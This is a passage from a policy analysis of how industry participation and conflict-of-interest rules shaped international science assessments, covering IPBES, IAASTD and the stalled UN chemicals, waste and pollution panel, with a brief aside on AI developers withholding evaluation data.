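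The finding on wild pollinators supports the case for restrictions, so Bayer and Syngenta probably didn't want it. The caveats suited them better, but the research on honeybees was mixed at the time. Nothing in the wording suggests that Thompson persuaded her colleagues to hide a known danger, though an outsider can't tell whether she softened a sentence.

Duperray and colleagues argue that IPBES took candidates' scientific and political positions into account when it selected experts, and that the selection and the procedures toned down the dispute over pesticides. The French policy institute IDDRI wanted future IPBES reports to cover in more depth the public policies and economic processes behind the direct causes of decline. Manufacturers can be fairly comfortable with a report that lists pesticides among several pressures and explains less about why farmers use so many. But governments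 also had reasons to avoid that subject, so the company authors may not have caused the omission.

Governments made more use of the pollinator report than of IAASTD, the agriculture report. IPBES's *Assessment Report on Pollinators, Pollination and Food Production* recounts that the parties to the UN biodiversity convention endorsed its main messages and that a group of countries formed a coalition to protect pollinators. But the pollinator report had a narrower subject than IAASTD and, unlike IAASTD, a permanent organisation to promote it, so the companies' decision to stay can't explain much of the difference.

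### When a threat to leave gives a company leverage

Threatening to leave gives a company leverage only if the assessment needs it to stay. IAASTD had promised to bring all sides of agriculture to a common understanding, so the companies' departure undermined one of its main purposes. IPBES, however, had promised a review of the evidence by individual experts, and if Thompson had resigned, nine other authors could have finished her chapter and few governments would have noticed.

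Even at IAASTD, the threat seems to have had little effect on the findings. In July 2007 the bureau told chapter authors to write more balanced text, but industry representatives complained that nobody passed this on with conviction. After the walkout, Watson said he was willing to discuss any wording that the companies could show was biased, a fair offer that left the burden of proof with them. According to Hilbeck, governments then accepted the synthesis on biotechnology without discussing it.

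The companies had more influence over how people received the report. Global Agriculture's *How the Science Media Failed the IAASTD* argued that parties usually abandon such talks when they expect to gain more by discrediting the result in public. Scoones thinks the dispute also allowed some governments to back away in support of their industries. The United States, Canada and Australia might well have objected anyway, but the companies' departure over the same complaint made it easier to call the report unbalanced.

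Organisers can reduce this leverage with a few rules:

- **Appoint individuals.** A company that holds a seat can vacate it in protest. An expert who serves in a personal capacity can resign too, but other experts can take over the work. An employer may still press its employee to leave, so the organisers need substitutes.
- **Let someone without a stake oversee the choice of authors.** The World Bank's evaluators recommended this, along with a formal, documented procedure. The companies' complaint about selection was their strongest, and it would have carried less weight if a neutral body had drawn up the shortlist.
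- **Print the disagreement.** The evaluators also wanted assessments to set out the main disputes and each side's interpretation of the evidence. A company author who can publish a reasoned dissent has less to gain from walking out, and a weaker excuse for it.
- **Enforce deadlines.** An author who delivers late can hold up a chapter without resigning. After one missed deadline, a colleague should take over the draft.
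- **Don't depend on the industry's money.** CropLife could threaten to stop paying because it was a donor. If organisers accept such money at all, they should collect it before the drafting starts.

These rules work best when a departing company withdraws only its people, but an AI developer could also withdraw evidence. If Anthropic or OpenAI ended an evaluator's access, nobody outside the company could replace the results of tests on its unreleased models, and the threat alone might make assessors careful about their wording. Organisers could agree with the developer in advance that data it has supplied will stay in the report if it leaves. To get data it hasn't yet supplied, they would need a regulator that can demand it, as the EU's AI Office can.

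## The UN chemicals panel: states negotiating the conflict-of-interest rule

Governments created the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution in June 2025. Over the previous three years, they had tried to settle its rules on industry before it began work. By early December 2026 it still had no conflict-of-interest policy and had not started an assessment. The panel stalled because governments could not agree on how to elect officers or run a meeting. The argument over industry took up negotiating time but did not cause the stall.

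The UN Environment Assembly decided in 2022 that pollution needed a scientific panel like the IPCC and IPBES. In its resolution, which UNEP quotes, the Assembly called for the panel to be able to "address potential conflicts of interest and safeguard commercially sensitive information". These aims are hard to combine, because addressing conflicts of interest requires openness about the experts, while protecting commercial information means keeping some of the evidence secret. Readers might therefore know who wrote a finding but be unable to check it.

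Both aims matter because manufacturers know so much about their chemicals. By some estimates, more than 350,000 chemicals are on the market, and most of those in use have little or no safety data available. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), which covers UN environmental talks, reports that the conflict-of-interest policy attracted attention partly because producers privately hold much of the data that does exist.

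### The industry's case for taking part

The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), the industry's global federation, made two submissions to the negotiators. ICCA's *Operating Principles Governing the Work of the Panel* (2023) cautions against "excluding one affiliation and its unique expertise by default". ICCA wants the panel to choose experts solely for their scientific rigour and proven expertise, whoever employs them. It accepts that the panel needs a comprehensive conflict-of-interest policy and suggests copying those of the ozone treaty, IPBES and the IPCC.

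This is a reasonable position. ICCA isn't asking for an exemption, and all three of its models have let company scientists write. The ozone panel is the best evidence for this position, because its engineers knew things that no dataset contained, such as how quickly a factory could switch to another solvent. A ban on company employees would keep out chemists who develop safer substitutes along with those whose employers are defending an old product.

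The ozone treaty and the IPCC differ on whether to publish experts' declarations, so a promise to copy both doesn't settle whether the public would see them. ICCA also refers to the "multitude of scientific information and knowledge" that industry has, but doesn't say what it is or whether companies would share it.

In *Needs and Questions the Panel May Handle* (2023), ICCA goes beyond membership. It wants industry to be able to contribute to the scientific evaluation of specific issues, and it wants the panel to consider social and economic impacts. It also asks for assessments based on risk, which would put the panel closer to the pesticide regulators than to IARC. Finally, ICCA wants the panel to reach its evaluations by consensus, which it thinks would help people accept them. But if company employees were among the authors, a strict consensus rule would let any one of them hold up a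 finding.

### The case for taking the data without the people

Schäffer and colleagues, 34 scientists and lawyers, wrote their 2023 paper to influence the same negotiations. They give four reasons to question the claim that the industry should be directly involved because it has data the panel needs.

Companies produce much of the data on chemicals because the law requires them to, and public databases already compile some of it. But companies do not always share it. Manufacturers did not give EU authorities nine of 35 studies on whether pesticides harm the developing nervous system, despite a legal duty to disclose them, and seven of the nine could have changed an assessment. A company that withheld a study from a regulator would not necessarily show it to a panel just because one of its employees was a member.

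The third problem is the quality of companies' evidence. One evaluation checked the files that companies had submitted to the EU on 1,932 chemicals made or imported in amounts over 1,000 tonnes a year. Only one file met the requirements in full. The others were incomplete, which doesn't mean their results were wrong, but it weakens the idea that companies have a complete body of evidence ready to contribute.

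Schäffer and colleagues' fourth argument, about relevance, is weaker. They expect the panel to need less data on the toxicity of single substances and more on how pollution spreads, how it builds up in people and wildlife, and how much companies make and sell of each chemical. Companies are an obvious source of production and sales figures, but the panel could get these without giving a company a seat, because observers can already submit data to the IPCC and IPBES.

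The paper is convincing about data, but ICCA's claim is also about expertise, and understanding why a production process is difficult to change takes more than data. Schäffer and colleagues would let experts with a conflict of interest contribute as observers, with no part in writing or decisions. That would work if the panel could question them, as IARC can question its invited specialists. It would work less well for tasks like that of the ozone engineers, who argued with one another until they agreed on what was feasible.

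Their main reason for keeping company experts out of the writing is the industry's record. In one review of 39 studies of the weedkiller atrazine, half of the industry-sponsored studies concluded that it did not harm animals' reproduction or development, compared with 18% of the others. They also describe a UN chemicals conference at which ICCA, CropLife and an American business group objected to a UNEP and World Health Organization report on hormone-disrupting chemicals. Everyone else with an interest in the report welcomed it, but the three groups got a footnote into the meeting's record saying that certain scientific groups still disputed the report's methods and conclusions.

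Schäffer and colleagues regard that footnote as manufactured doubt. It also shows a weakness in the Oxford proposal to let an industry council add footnotes to the UN's AI report. The chemicals footnote attributed the dispute to "certain scientific groups", so a reader would not have known that trade associations had asked for it. Any footnote the council adds should therefore name the industry that requested it.

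### Strict definitions, audits and transparency

Schäffer and colleagues recommend much stricter rules than the IPCC's. They would bar anyone with a conflict of interest from being an author, without the IPCC's exception for people who make a "unique contribution". They also want the panel to settle whether a benefit to an expert's employer counts as a benefit to the expert, which the IPCC's policy doesn't make clear. This is probably the most important part of the policy for company scientists, since a test of personal gain alone would clear most of them.

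Schäffer and colleagues' most original proposal is an independent audit team that would check whether the panel followed its own conflict-of-interest rules and examine the finished reports for impartiality and scientific soundness. Checking compliance with the rules would have been useful at the IPCC, where nobody outside checks how the working groups handle authors' forms. Auditing the reports is riskier, because somebody would have to choose the auditors, and a company or government that disliked a finding could lobby the auditors to reopen it. Schäffer and colleagues recognise that audits could cause delay and suggest doing them at random or in rotation.

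They also ask the panel not to confuse conflicts of interest with "legitimate interests", such as a scientist's research interests or a position advising a campaign group. The distinction is fair, since critics often use "everyone has biases" to excuse a financial tie. But it is more lenient towards campaigners than companies, and the IPCC's trouble over a Greenpeace scenario suggests that the panel would need some rule for campaigners too.

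The paper's disclosures show how hard it is to decide what counts as a conflict of interest. The authors declare no competing financial interest, then list their outside roles, including two authors' paid work for a company called Sudoc, which one of the two co-founded. Other authors work for Greenpeace's research laboratories and the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaigning legal group. The authors deserve credit for listing these ties, and none of the ties undermines their argument, but a chemical company would surely call some of them conflicts.

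Schäffer has also compared the chemical industry with tobacco companies, whose role the World Health Organization restricted in its work on smoking (UBC IRES's *Scientists Flag Conflicts of Interest Ahead of UN Plastic and Chemical Talks*). The comparison is too strong because many chemical companies are replacing harmful substances with safer ones, as his own paper says.

### What the draft policy left open

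UNEP's staff offered a first draft, *Proposal for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel*, in November 2023. Negotiators had gone through only part of it by January 2026, when IPEN, an international network of groups that campaign on toxic chemicals, set out its position on the disputed passages. The table draws on IPEN's *Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel* (2026) and on reports of the earlier talks.

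| Question | What IPEN wants | Narrower alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Which interests count? | Those from the past four years | Current ones only |
| Who has to follow the policy? | All experts and partner organisations involved in the work | Fewer roles, or different rules for different roles |
| What must people disclose? | Every real, potential or apparent conflict | Only interests that are "significant and relevant" |
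| What does the conflict-of-interest committee do? | Reviews disclosures, manages conflicts and recommends ways to prevent them | Reviews disclosures |

The third row probably matters most. If people need to disclose only significant and relevant interests, they make the first judgement about what qualifies, and the committee never sees what they leave out. IPEN is right that the committee should make that judgement. Unlike a rule about current interests, the four-year rule would cover a toxicologist who left a pesticide manufacturer last year. Four years is slightly more lenient than the five years the EU's AI panel uses for most ties.

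IPEN (2025) also wanted the panel to publish all disclosures online, together with its evaluation of them. The evaluation is the more useful part, because most bodies that publish declarations don't explain why they cleared someone.

A separate draft document, on how the panel prepares its reports, has a section on commercial secrets. IPEN wants governments to delete that section or reduce it to a statement that nobody may treat information on health and environmental safety as confidential. It points out that neither the IPCC nor IPBES has a procedure for protecting company secrets. Deleting the section would be hard to reconcile with the 2022 resolution's request for such protection. The short statement is better because it would let a company keep its recipes and customer lists private but not its toxicity test results.

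Private funding also raises concerns about influence. Under the draft financial rules, private contributions could not exceed public ones in any two-year period. IPEN supports this limit, but it is generous because private donors could still provide half of the budget. The founding document already bars donors from attaching conditions or steering the panel's work.

### How the first plenary stalled

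Negotiators had hoped to finish the founding document at their June 2024 session but did not. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 June 2024* (2024), they spent parts of two days on the conflict-of-interest policy, and some delegates complained afterwards that this and other subjects they considered inessential had taken too much time. Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, reminded them that the IPCC and IPBES had settled many such questions after they were founded. The conflict-of-interest talks can explain only a small part of the delay, though. The deeper disagreements were about who would control the panel and whom it would serve.

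A year later governments founded the panel in Punta del Este, Uruguay, and passed the unfinished policy on to its first plenary. The plenary met in Geneva from 2 to 6 February 2026, with more than 700 participants, but did not reach the policy. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) records that delegates could not adopt rules of procedure and therefore could not adopt an agenda. They agreed on 12 of the 50 draft rules. They did not set up a trust fund, choose a location for the secretariat or set a date for the next session.

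The main obstacle was the election of the panel's bureau, on which each region was to have seats. Eastern Europe had more candidates than seats, and Russia opposed any vote that its nominee might lose. Colombia proposed borrowing the UN Environment Assembly's rules for the rest of the session, which would have allowed a vote, and many countries supported it. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Asia-Pacific group, opposed this, as did Russia, Brazil, Argentina and several others. They wanted the panel to finish its own rules first. Delegates elected a chair, Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile, and most of the bureau, because nobody contested those seats.

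Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the week describes disputes between states but no company or trade association blocking a decision. The Bulletin could not tell whether the cause of the delay was geopolitics, entrenched economic interests or a wish to weaken the science of pollution. Some of the states that resisted have large oil and petrochemical sectors, which might suggest industry influence, and Saudi Arabia had also fought in 2024 to keep the words "prevention focused" in dispute. Companies that dislike regulation may well benefit from the delay, but that isn't evidence that they caused it.

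Progress since then has been slow. The chair held an informal meeting on the rules of procedure in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October 2026. Only panel members and the European Union could attend, and each could send up to two experts (United Nations (2026)), so neither ICCA nor IPEN could observe. Ninety members took part, according to Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* (2026). The secretariat posted the resulting documents on 11 November and planned an online briefing for 14 December. The first plenary has not yet resumed, and the conflict-of-interest policy must wait at least until it does. One observer in Geneva thought a first assessment by 2030 would be very ambitious.

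### Rules first or work first

Writing the rules before appointing experts lets governments discuss what should disqualify an expert without discussing a particular person, because nobody has a seat to defend yet. Bodies that start work first lose this advantage. IPBES adopted its policy when a Syngenta employee was already writing about pesticides, and the UN's AI panel, which began without detailed rules, has to write them for members already in place.

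The drawback of having governments negotiate the rule is that they can delay the science for as long as they disagree. The AI panel published its first report less than a year after governments created it, while the chemicals panel has had longer and has produced nothing. The IPCC worked for 23 years without a conflict-of-interest policy, and few people would say that it should have waited for one.

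The chemicals panel's plenary failed over voting and procedure, so it is weak evidence against settling the conflict-of-interest rule early and better evidence against leaving everything to a first meeting. Members have already agreed that substantive decisions need consensus. That presumably includes the conflict-of-interest rule, so a single government could block it even after the rules of procedure are in place.

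Governments could avoid much of this by naming an existing policy in the decision that creates a panel and applying it until the panel adopts its own. The ozone treaty's policy would have been a plausible choice for chemicals, because ICCA had recommended it as a model and it provides for the published declarations that IPEN wanted. Schäffer and colleagues would have objected that it lets company employees serve as authors, but the present arrangement gives them no policy at all. The timing matters, because Russia already knew which vote it might lose when Colombia proposed borrowing another body's rules.
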